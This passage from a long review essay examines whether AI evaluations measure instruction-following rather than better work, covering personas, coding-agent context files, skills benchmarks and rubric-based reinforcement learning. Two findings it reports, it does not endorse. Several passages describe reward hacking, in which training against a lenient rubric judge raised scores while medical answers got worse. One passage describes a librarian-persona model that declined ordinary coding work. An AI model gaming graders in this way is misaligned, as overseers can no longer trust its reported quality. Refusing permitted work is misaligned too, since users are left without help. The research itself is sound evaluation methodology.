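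The other two metrics also overlap with the prompt, though this isn't obvious from their names. Empathy Support rewards answers that acknowledge feelings, use supportive and non-judgmental language and ask open questions, all of which the system prompt requests. Safety Boundary requires the exact crisis message that the system prompt prescribes when there are signs of a crisis, and forbids it otherwise.

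This overlap is harmless for choosing a model, because all four candidates received the same prompt and the scores show which followed it best. The low adherence scores were also a useful warning. Stacchio and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1, which also had the highest empathy score (0.938).

Stacchio and colleagues go further in their conclusions, writing that the non-verbal information "improves the perception of empathy" and that the study gives initial evidence of better interaction between people and AI. The evidence for users' perceptions comes from five members of their own research group, who talked to the finished chatbot for five minutes and filled in questionnaires. Nobody used a version without the facial data, so the high ratings for likeability and intelligence can't show that the data improved anything. The researchers do call the pilot formative and too small to generalise from,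 and they plan a larger trial.

They justify the missing comparison partly by citing an earlier experiment by Arjmand and colleagues, in which 18 people talked to a humanoid robot about past pain. Those whose robot responded to their emotions rated it higher for empathy and trust than those whose robot gave neutral acknowledgements. The experiment did compare the two conditions using participants' own ratings, but the robot also used facial displays and head movements, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adding emotional data to a prompt.

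If the planned trial compares the chatbot with a text-only version, the existing judge metrics would be a poor outcome measure. A text-only chatbot has no facial data to use, so it would lose marks on adherence however comforting it was. A fairer measure could be whether users felt understood, rated without knowing which version they had.

In work on persona vectors, the same overlap is deliberate and harmless. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 to adjust a model's personality through its internal activations, without rewriting its prompt. A language model turns a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy, into pairs of opposing system prompts, one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, along with test questions and a scoring rubric. The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning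 from Human Feedback* (2025), the persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it.

As with *PERSONA*, the shared description suits the claim, because a rubric based on a different idea of sycophancy could miss a successful change. In Lin's terms, a high score is evidence of manipulation validity. A claim that the steered model had become more useful would need a separate outcome measure.

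Chen and colleagues also measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that is independent of the rubric because it is scored with an answer key. It can reveal a loss of ability that a trait score would miss. Researchers can also monitor a trait without a judge by checking how far the model's activations point along the vector. This measurement is only partly independent because the vector and the rubric come from the same description, so agreement between them does not confirm that either one captures sycophancy as other people understand it.

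### Personas that changed decisions

The strongest evidence that a persona can change more than wording comes from a simulated hospital department. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) had seven AI agents discuss 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which worn discs or bones in the neck press on the spinal cord. One agent chaired the meeting and decided whether to operate now, order more tests or treat the patient without surgery. The researchers changed only the prompts of the chair and its deputy. The other specialists' opening statements were generated once per case and reused word for word, so the evidence stayed the same.

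Bai and colleagues gave the chair either no persona or a consultative, autocratic or avoidant one, and wrote each persona in two ways. One version gave rules of conduct, such as telling the autocratic chair to decide quickly and dismiss objections. The other described only character, such as self-esteem that depends on being right, and did not mention treatment, tests, the patient's family or how to run the meeting.

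| Persona | Behavior | No persona | Rules | Traits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic | Operate now | 57% | 93% | 77.5% |
| Autocratic | Warning signs left unaddressed | 50.0% | 71.8% | 50.1% |
| Autocratic | Plan includes a fallback | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoidant | Operate now | 57% | 2% | 15% |
| Avoidant | Tests ordered per run | 2.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Avoidant | Family involved in the decision | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

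The figures for rules alone would prove little, since a chair prompted to rule quickly is following instructions when it does so. The traits-only version, which describes character and doesn't mention surgery, is a much better test. It still changed how often the chair chose to operate at once, keeping 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant one. Both effects were statistically clear.

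The table also includes behavior that the prompts explicitly requested. The autocratic chair's rules required a short plan without elaborate fallbacks, and the avoidant chair's rules required it to shift the decision onto the family. Bai and colleagues treat these two results as manipulation checks, and both effects largely or entirely disappeared when the rules were removed. Scoring them as outcomes would have counted compliance with the rules as an effect of personality.

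This result differs sharply from what Han and colleagues found, and several differences between the studies could explain why. The chair's traits bear directly on the decision, since someone anxious about blame has a reason to delay an operation. The decision was also close, as the chair without a persona chose to operate in just over half of its runs. The model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is newer than any that Han and colleagues tested. Bai and colleagues repeated the rules version on ten cases with a second model and got similar results.

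Changed decisions are not necessarily better ones. Bai and colleagues did not grade the decisions, and they leave that to clinicians who don't know which chair made each one. The published treatment can't serve as an answer key because it was only one surgical team's choice.

The autocratic and avoidant personas made the chair more predictable without making it any more responsive to the patient. Without a persona, the chair reached the same decision in all three runs of a case only 50% of the time. That rose to 85% with the autocratic rules and 90% with the avoidant ones. Some developers of clinical AI treat agreement between runs as a sign of reliability, but a chair that nearly always operates will usually reach the same decision in every run, whatever the case. Bai and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce agreement in 81% of cases with the autocratic rules and 86% with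 the avoidant ones.

One case shows how this could go wrong. A 75-year-old man had trouble walking, and his scans were consistent with both a compressed spinal cord and a build-up of fluid in the brain. The chair without a persona reached three different conclusions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose neck surgery every time and never mentioned the fluid. The man's real surgeons also operated on his neck first, but his walking got worse over the next year, and he then needed a shunt to drain the fluid.

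Other persona studies also find changes in behavior more readily than improvements. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) tested personas on programming tasks that leading models already solve almost perfectly, and concluded that a persona was "not a quality lever". Given a librarian persona, one model hedged and declined to write code, although nothing in the prompt told it to. A comparable model from another company hardly changed. The refusals are an exploratory finding, but they show that a persona can make behavior worse. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) reports meaningful changes in how models play, and notes that earlier persona studies conflict, sometimes within a single paper.

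*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) uses an outcome that no prompt writer could influence, the recorded responses of real people in psychology experiments. The researchers added facts about each participant to the prompt, formatted as an interview, and measured whether the model predicted that person's responses more accurately. The added facts made only a minor difference, even in experiments on development, where a participant's age is known to matter.

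## Whether agents that follow instructions do better work

Coding agents are well suited to studies that measure adherence separately from results. Researchers can check a log of the agent's commands to see whether it followed its instructions. They can then check whether the finished program works by running tests that the agent never sees, which don't need an LLM judge.

Developers give these agents standing instructions in two main forms, context files and skills. A context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, applies to one repository, the folder that holds a project's code and documents. The agent's software loads it at the start of every session. It might describe how the code is organised, which tool to use for installing packages and how to run the tests. A skill covers one kind of work in any project and may include scripts and templates. The agent opens a skill only after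 judging it relevant.

### Context files

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether context files help agents fix bugs and add features. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark drawn from 11 popular Python repositories that have no context files. They also built CTXBench, with 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had added context files. An agent solved a task only if its code passed every test. For 25 CTXBench tasks, the researchers loosened tests that had demanded incidental details, such as the exact wording of an error message.

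Four agents attempted each task once in each condition. In the control condition, the agent had no context file. In the second condition, it had a file that a language model generated with the command the agent's developer recommends. CTXBench also had a third condition, in which the agent had the repository developers' own file.

| Benchmark and condition | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 Mini | Qwen3-30B | Mean |
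|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, no file | 59.9% | 56.6% | 47.7% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| SWE-bench Lite, generated file | 58.7% | 54.4% | 47.6% | 32.4% | 48.3% |
| CTXBench, no file | 73.2% | 65.2% | 54.3% | 45.7% | 59.6% |
| CTXBench, generated file | 65.2% | 68.1% | 50.7% | 47.1% | 57.8% |
| CTXBench, developers' file | 70.3% | 68.1% | 55.8% | 53.6% | 62.0% |

Neither the developers' files nor the generated ones changed the success rate significantly, but the rate was about four points higher with the developers' files than with the generated ones (p = 0.038). Generated files raised the cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench, and the developers' files raised it by about as much.

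According to the logs, the agents took the files into account. With a context file, they ran more tests and searched and read more of the code. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of that difference may come from the projects, since developers are more likely to mention uv if their project uses it. The increase in testing is better evidence because it comes from comparing the same agent on the same tasks with and without a file.

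Here, adherence rose without an improvement in quality. In a follow-up experiment that came close to isolating the effect of the testing instructions, Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing section from the generated files and had GPT-5.2 repeat the tasks. Costs fell by 21% on CTXBench and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, and the success rate did not change significantly on either.

A likely reason is that the generated files mostly repeated what the agent could read elsewhere in the repository. When the researchers deleted the other documentation, the generated files raised success by 2.7 points on average. Most of the generated files contained overviews of the code, but these did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner.

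The results are consistent with a modest benefit. On CTXBench, the differences and their p-values imply a standard error of about two points, so the developers' files might have changed the success rate by about −2 to +6 points. All the repositories were in Python, which models are well trained on, and newer models have since replaced the four models the study tested.

The tests also miss part of what context files are for. If a team wants everyone to manage packages with uv, an agent that uses uv has done what the team wanted, even if the program would have worked anyway. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend using the files for unusual requirements like this. But their results are evidence against assuming that an agent that follows the file will write more programs that work. Jarmak (2026) similarly reports in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, based on a broad review of research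 and practice, that improvements to one part of an agent system often fail to improve the finished task.

### Giving points for running tests

Suppose a rubric for the CTXBench runs gave 70 points for passing the hidden tests and 30 for running the repository's own tests, as the context file directs. The study reports how often agents used each tool on average, not the share of runs that would have earned the 30 points, so suppose that share was 50% without a context file and 90% with one.

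The inflation formula then gives these changes in score:

- developers' files: 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 2.4 = 13.7 points
- generated files: 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 1.8 = 10.7 points

Agents given the generated files cost 23% more to run and solved slightly fewer tasks, but on this rubric the files would look like a clear improvement. They would score higher than no file even if the share of runs that earned the testing points rose by just over four percentage points, rather than the assumed 40.

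A rubric item that named a tool would produce an even larger gap. Agents used uv fewer than 0.01 times per task when no file mentioned it, so fewer than 1% of those runs could have earned points for using it.

The rubric gives 70 points for working code and 30 for testing it. The main purpose of testing is to produce working code, which the 70 points already reward, and in these runs testing did not detectably improve the result. Crediting testing as good practice would be reasonable if nobody had a better way to check the code, since a reviewer would rather receive code that the agent has tested.

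### What a small equivalence test can rule out

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) varied how agents received context. The study used 17 tasks based on real changes to three Python repositories. Codex, running GPT-5.5, attempted all 17, and Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted 15. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times with no context, three times with the whole context file in its prompt, and three times with a set of wiki pages to consult when needed, for a total of 288 scored runs.

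| Context | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is significant, but a small study can easily miss a real effect. Khatri therefore added an equivalence test, which checks whether the plausible range for a difference fits entirely inside a chosen margin. The range fitted within 10 points either way for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, so the context probably did not have a very large effect on these tasks. It could still have had a smaller one, since an eight-point improvement would fall inside both margins.

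Even those margins are less secure than they look, because most tasks were so easy or so hard for an agent that it always passed or always failed, whatever context it had. These tasks contribute differences of zero, which narrow the plausible range without showing how context affects tasks of medium difficulty. In Khatri's simulations, a study with 17 tasks would detect a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time, and reliably detecting an effect of 10 points would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri therefore presents the margins as descriptive, not firm proof of equivalence.

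Four of the tasks were of middling difficulty for Codex. It passed 7 of 12 runs on them without context and 5 of 12 with each kind of context, a difference of only two runs. Six of the 15 shared tasks were of middling difficulty for only one of the two agents. Tasks chosen to suit one agent may therefore leave another little room to improve or get worse.

Khatri also examined why agents narrowly failed. In one task, the agent should have refreshed a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after the login had failed. The file could hardly have prevented this, because the problem was a poor design choice rather than missing facts about the repository. To check whether the context had any effect, Khatri reran two of the near misses in what the study calls a "manipulation-validity probe". But the probe recorded whether the code passed, so it again measured the outcome rather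 than adherence.

Better evidence of adherence comes from opshin, a repository whose context file says that the full test set takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt without context, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt and 1.67 times with the wiki page. Only four tasks allowed a paired comparison, and the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.25). If the drop is real, the agent followed the file by running the full set less often, and a rubric that gave points for running it would have penalised the agent for doing so. Whether a criterion rewards adherence therefore depends on what the file tells the agent to do.

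### Skills scored by fixed tests

Skills could help more than context files, because they can contain expertise that the model lacks and can't find in the repository. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of skills on 87 tasks in eight fields. Each of 18 combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without. A fixed program checked the result of every attempt, so the scores did not depend on a judge's opinion.

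The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points, and the pass rate rose on average in every field.

| Field | Tasks | Gain, points | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% |
| Media and content production | 5 | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% |
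| Finance and economics | 9 | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% |
| Office work | 14 | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% |

Li and colleagues recognised that a skill could give away the answer, in which case "the measurement collapses into instruction-following". They therefore required contributors to write each skill independently of the benchmark and to make it teach a whole class of problems. The task instructions never name a skill. An automated check rejects any submission whose skill contains the task's file names or paths, special constants, commands copied from the reference solution, or the expected output. A human reviewer then examines the submissions that pass.

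These rules reduce the overlap between treatment and test by restricting the treatment, whereas Slavin and Madden restricted the test, but some overlap remains. Li and colleagues studied the skills behind the ten largest gains and found that the skills often included details of the file formats that the checking program requires. An agent without the skill might do the analysis correctly and still fail because of the format. Knowing the format is a real benefit if users need it, but if only the checking program does, the agent gains points for adherence. The average gain combines both cases, so a fixed test is not necessarily independent of the treatment.

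The average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates what a typical skill would add to typical work, because reviewers rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between the conditions.

Some of the improvement could come from giving the agent more text, regardless of its content. Li and colleagues had no control condition with irrelevant text of the same length. They did have three of the agents write their own skills before attempting the tasks, and these agents scored 8 to 12 points lower than they did with no skills. Extra text alone evidently isn't enough, although the agents also spent effort writing the skills and sometimes failed to find them afterwards. Length did not seem to help either, since tasks with compact skills improved by 19.0 points and those with the most comprehensive skills by only 0.7.

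Pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest fall was 7.4 points, or four fewer passes in 54 attempts, so chance could account for much of the decline. The ten largest gains averaged 67 points. Judging from the logs, some skills seem to have caused harm by prescribing a needlessly elaborate procedure, displacing a better method that the agent would have used by default, or leading the agent to a solver it couldn't debug. In such cases, a rubric for adherence would reward the steps that made the agent fail.

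The 11.6-point gain in software engineering is still much larger than any gain Gloaguen and colleagues found for context files. Differences in content probably explain much of the gap, because the *SkillsBench* skills supply specialist procedures and the context files mostly repeated existing documentation. Choosing tasks that showed a difference would widen the gap further. We can't resolve the question from Khatri's results, because the margin for Codex is wide enough to include an 11.6-point gain.

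### Skills that the agent has to find

*SkillsBench* supplied agents with skills already chosen to suit each task. In practice, an agent may have dozens of skills installed, most of them irrelevant, and has to recognise which one applies. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to measure in *SkillBuffBench* how much of the benefit remains when agents have to make that choice, but they have published only the design so far.

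The benchmark has three conditions: no skill, a skill picked for the task by a person, and a library from which the agent must choose. The prompt is the same in all three and never mentions a skill. If an agent scored 40% without a skill, 60% with the skill picked by a person, and 50% with the library, the skill's content would add 20 percentage points, and the agent would lose half of that benefit because it had to find the skill itself.

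Dong and colleagues will also record which skills the agent was offered, which it loaded and which it used, and keep this record separate from the score. If an agent fails in the library condition, they can tell whether it never opened the right skill or opened it and still produced poor work. They plan to run 11 recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, in each of four harnesses. They will repeat every condition with memory on and off, because agents may remember earlier tasks. The plan comes to 3,168 runs.

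The scoring rules make it hard to earn credit just by following the right steps. In one task, an agent must identify a crystal from an X-ray pattern and measure its structure. The score combines the accuracy of those measurements with two measures of how well the agent's model fits the pattern, but an agent that identifies the wrong crystal gets zero, however good the fit.

The benchmark has only four tasks so far, two in materials science and two in biology. Dong and colleagues plan to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing four tasks at random from this set, with repeats allowed. Only 35 combinations are possible, so the ranges will be crude. The expert who contributes a task also supplies its skill and chooses its scoring criteria, so the skill and the criteria could easily overlap by accident. Outsiders won't be able to check for this because the text of the skills is private. The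 team does ban task-specific answers from skills, though, much as *SkillsBench* does.

### Criteria chosen by contrast

*SkillForgeBench* is by a different Li and colleagues, most of them at WeChat AI and universities in Hong Kong, Abu Dhabi and Montreal. Its criteria come from comparing a reference agent's runs with and without the skill, and no criterion rewards anything the agent did better without the skill.

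This can create a difference between the conditions. Suppose, for example, that good work on a task might include 20 things. The skill raises the chance of five of them from 30% to 80%. It lowers the chance of another five from 80% to 30%, because the agent is busy with the first five, and leaves the other ten at 60%. Overall, the skill doesn't improve the work.

On average, 5.5 of the 20 things will appear only in the reference run with the skill. If those became the criteria, new runs with the skill would score about 23 points higher than new runs without it. Adding the six things that both reference runs included would reduce the gap to about 11 points. The gap would disappear only if the rubric also included the 5.5 that appeared only in the run without the skill. The gap arises because the rubric includes the skill's real benefits but leaves out most of its real drawbacks. Chance differences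 between the two reference runs don't cause it, since they would not recur in new runs.

Li and colleagues told the drafting agent that crediting the skill with something both runs did is the "cardinal sin". They also barred criteria that mention the reference run's own files or commands, so that another agent can pass by a different route. Criteria about the agent's working process depend most heavily on the skill, but they apply only to runs that had it, so they can't inflate the reported gain. The instructions say that only the skill-specific criteria should count toward the measured effect of the skill, but the published scores average all the criteria for finished work. In the invented example, this averaging would give a gap of 11 points instead of 23.

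Many criteria also overlap with the user's request. In a task on the world's nickel supply, the user asks the agent to check a common claim about Indonesia's share, with sources and caveats, and one criterion requires this check. Another requires reusable parameter definitions with scaling formulas, which the user did not ask for. The overlap helps explain why agents without the skill still met most of the criteria.

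The results by type of criterion are informative. These are the average gains from having the skill, across the eight models tested.

| Type of criterion | Gain in criteria met, points | Gain in tasks with every such criterion met, points |
|---|---|---|
| Producing a finished file or report that someone can inspect | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| Following the required structure and reporting conventions | 7.7 | 14.5 |
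| Applying the skill's specialist concepts | 5.2 | 10.2 |

The skill helped least with producing the deliverable and most with putting it in the required form. This pattern is consistent with agents following instructions without doing better work, but some users do need a particular structure, and applying specialist concepts correctly may well improve the work. The table can't separate adherence from better work, because the definitions of all three types refer in some way to what the skill or task requires.

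Two experts also rated a sample of 1,611 criteria, giving them an average of about 4.5 out of 5. For finished work, they judged whether each criterion was relevant, observable and distinct from the others. Nobody asked them whether a competent agent without the skill would have had a reason to meet it, so the ratings don't address the built-in difference.

Li and colleagues checked the judge more thoroughly. The judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with human graders on 96% of decisions. Because GPT-5.5 had also helped to write the tasks, they left OpenAI's models out of the comparison. They then had Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 regrade three models on 50 of the tasks, and it ranked them in the same order. But the two judges differed widely on the size of the gain. On those 50 tasks, the skill raised Opus 4.8's share of criteria met by 3.8 points according to GPT-5.5 and by 10.1 points according to Sonnet 5.5.

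Li and colleagues say that runs with the skill test whether an agent can follow explicit procedures, and the criteria suit that claim well. They say that runs without the skill test whether an agent can complete complex work "without external guidance". This claim is weaker, because an agent may do the work well and still miss a convention that only the skill describes.

They also conclude that stronger models make better use of skills. The skill raised the share of tasks on which a model met every criterion by 19.2 points for Opus 4.8 and 5.8 for Haiku 4.5. But it raised the share of individual criteria met by almost the same amount for both, 5.9 and 5.7 points. Much of the contrast could come from the all-or-nothing scoring. If a task has eight independent criteria, raising the chance of meeting each from 79.8% to 85.7% raises the chance of meeting all eight by about 13 points, while raising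 it from 64.3% to 70.0% adds only about three.

Three models ran in the same harness on this benchmark and on *SkillsBench*, which allows a rough comparison of the two ways of scoring.

| Model | Gain on SkillsBench, points | Gain on SkillForgeBench, every criterion met, points |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.4 | 19.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20.6 | 8.9 |

The second column isn't higher throughout, as it probably would be if choosing criteria by contrast had greatly inflated the scores. But the tasks and skills differ so much between the benchmarks that moderate inflation could easily go unnoticed. Measuring it would require an independent test of the same finished work, such as asking experts which of two reports they would rather use without telling them which agent had the skill.

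## Whether gains from training hold on other tests

A skill or a persona affects a model only while it is in the prompt, but training changes the model itself. Researchers can train a model to score well on a rubric, then test it on something else without the rubric. Several studies from 2026 did this. Some used a rubric score as the training reward, and others used training meant to make a model behave ethically.

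### How a rubric becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt at a task. In mathematics or programming, the reward can come from an answer key or a set of tests. Medical advice has neither, so some developers use rubric-based reinforcement learning, in which an LLM judge marks each answer against a list of weighted criteria written for that question. The reward is the share of available points the answer earns.

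The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose four answers to one of the dilemmas in the invented study score 40, 50, 60 and 70. The average is 55, so training makes answers like the last two more likely and answers like the first two less likely. The rubric is never in the model's prompt, but training still shifts the model toward whatever the judge scores highly. The model doesn't need to reason about the grader for this to happen, though some models apparently do.

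Enough training against a rubric will almost certainly raise a model's score on that rubric. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, write that such a score is "guaranteed to rise" and therefore cannot by itself be used to tell whether the model improved.

Testing on new questions doesn't solve the problem if the answers are graded on the same kind of criteria. When the invented study added a paragraph to the prompt, only three of the ten rubric items measured adherence. If the researcher trained the model with all ten items as the reward, the other seven would also be in doubt. The model might learn that listing everyone affected earns the points for considering them, even if the list doesn't change its advice. Slavin and Madden's fourth rule fits this case best because it excludes tests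 in a format that only the treated group has practised.

### Points that only the training judge would give

A rubric score can rise without better answers if the training judge gives points that an answer hasn't earned, or if the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out things that matter. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

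Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical questions and separately on science questions. For each subject, they did one training run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers with the same rubrics. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92% of the criteria in each subject.

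Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. These figures are conservative because credit counted as earned if even one panel member accepted it.

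In the invented study, the judge's random errors shrank the gap between the two conditions. But once training has taught a model which kinds of answer the judge overrates, the judge's errors are no longer random, and they widen the gap between the trained and untrained models.

The judge made a few types of error. It gave credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one, for a claim that the answer only implied, or for the right general topic when the criterion required a specific claim. GPT-OSS-120B made the same types of error in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

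### Accurate marking and worse answers

A better judge addresses only the first of the two faults. To look for the second, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the untrained model with answers from the medical run that used the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. Hiding which model wrote each answer would not remove this kind of disagreement, because the rubric favors the trained model.

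On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored higher only for completeness, by 1.07 points. They scored lower by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. AI judges usually rate longer answers higher, but here they rated the shorter ones higher overall, so length bias can't explain the result.

The rubrics' content may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts. Most of the weight was on items that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and very little was on items that forbid something or require the judge to check whether a statement is true.

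| What the criterion rewards | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including something | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Being correct or avoiding something | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The first row adds about 13.4 points to the total score and the second subtracts about 0.2, so the total alone would show a gain of roughly 13 points. Changing the weights would not have exposed the problem, because the same answers would still have gained more than six points if the two kinds of criterion had counted equally. The few criteria on correctness and avoidance evidently missed most of what the judges disliked when they had no rubric. It is easier for a rubric's author to list facts that a good answer should include than to list every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

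Mahmoud and colleagues call this part of their analysis correlational because they didn't retrain the model with differently balanced rubrics. Their computing budget allowed only one run per configuration, and no people compared the answers. The damage was also smaller in science, where the model trained with the strong judge won 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

They also devised a measure of how thoroughly a model has learned its rubric. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities, the less difference the rubric makes, because the model already writes as if it had the rubric. Within each run, this closeness had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's rubric score. The measure is useful for deciding when to stop a run with a weak judge,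 whose own scores keep rising after the panel's have peaked. But it measures only adherence to the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the measure improved until the end, yet the panel still preferred the untrained model when it judged without the rubric.

### Criteria that physicians agreed on

Mahmoud and colleagues used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, as an outside check. With the weak judge, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the score was still rising when training ended. HealthBench would count as independent under the What Works Clearinghouse's rule on authorship, because different people wrote the training rubrics, but its content is less independent, because 76.1% of its weight, like the training rubrics, rewards including something.

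*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports separate scores for two sets of HealthBench criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, with rubric rewards, then measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising clinicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria cover whether the answer gets the decision right for the user, for example by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care.

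Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both, so the difference in direction comes from the criteria. The pattern appeared in all three repetitions of the training and in a model twice the size. In another repetition with more frequent checks, most of the fall in appropriateness came within the first 50 of 300 training steps.

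The trained model wrote about four times as much as the untrained one. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in verbose text. Appropriateness also fell when scored by a judge from the same family as the training judge, but by less. A study that used its training judge for the final evaluation would therefore have understated the drop.

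The researchers repeated the training in three other subjects, with an appropriateness score for each. They also had two judges compare the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric and without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Subject | Change in appropriateness, points | Untrained model preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained model preferred, GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
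| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

On writing tasks, every measure improved, so a rubric reward doesn't necessarily make answers worse. The researchers leave the reason open, though they suggest that a model may work added material into a piece of writing but tack it onto medical advice.

In the science row, two capable judges reached opposite verdicts on nearly every pair, so removing the rubric does not by itself produce a neutral measure. Tests with an answer key are more dependable, though they cover less. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the model's score rose from 41.1% to 44.7% after training. On MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams, it fell from 65.2% to 62.6%. Both changes are small compared with the changes in appropriateness,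 which suggests that the training mainly altered how the model answers rather than its knowledge.

A language model applied the physicians' criteria, and no clinician read the answers. The study covered only single replies, although a doctor would normally ask questions before giving advice.

### How adding up points lets easy ones replace hard ones

Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts more of the blame on adding up the points, because several trivial successes can then offset a serious failure.

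The researchers first tested this on the untrained model by editing its answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how each edit changed the reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary and risky test did not lower the reward, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. An answer could therefore drop its key recommendation, name one more relevant item and gain about six points.

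In the invented study, adherence points could also hide a 38-point fall in the quality of the advice. A prompt would produce that result only by bad luck, but reinforcement learning tends to produce it because it reinforces whatever raises the total score most easily.

They then retrained the model with the medical criteria, changing either how the criteria made up the reward or another feature of the training.

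| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added up, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Points added up, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Shortening the answers barely helped, so the harm came more from their content and omissions than from their length. Giving credit only for complete groups recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and a single overall mark recovered nearly 40%. The criteria were identical in both cases, which is good evidence that adding up the points caused part of the loss.

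Adding up the criteria did not cause the whole drop. ProRubric, the researchers' own method, groups the criteria, rewrites them, and cancels a group's credit if the answer has a failure such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8, still 17 points below the untrained model, with answers about three times as long. Part of this gap remains because ProRubric still adds up the groups. But no method of combining criteria can penalize a fault that none of them mentions, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation probably accounts for some of the rest. In science, regrouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost.

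The highest appropriateness score, 66.3, came from training the model to imitate example answers from the same collection, without any rubric reward. But this training lowered the model's scores on both GPQA-Diamond and MedQA by more than five points.

### A rubric whose gains reached other measures

The study by Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard is a counterexample. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite a user's question as a search query. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into a rubric with four criteria: the query should keep the question's meaning, keep its names and dates, be specific, and be well formed.

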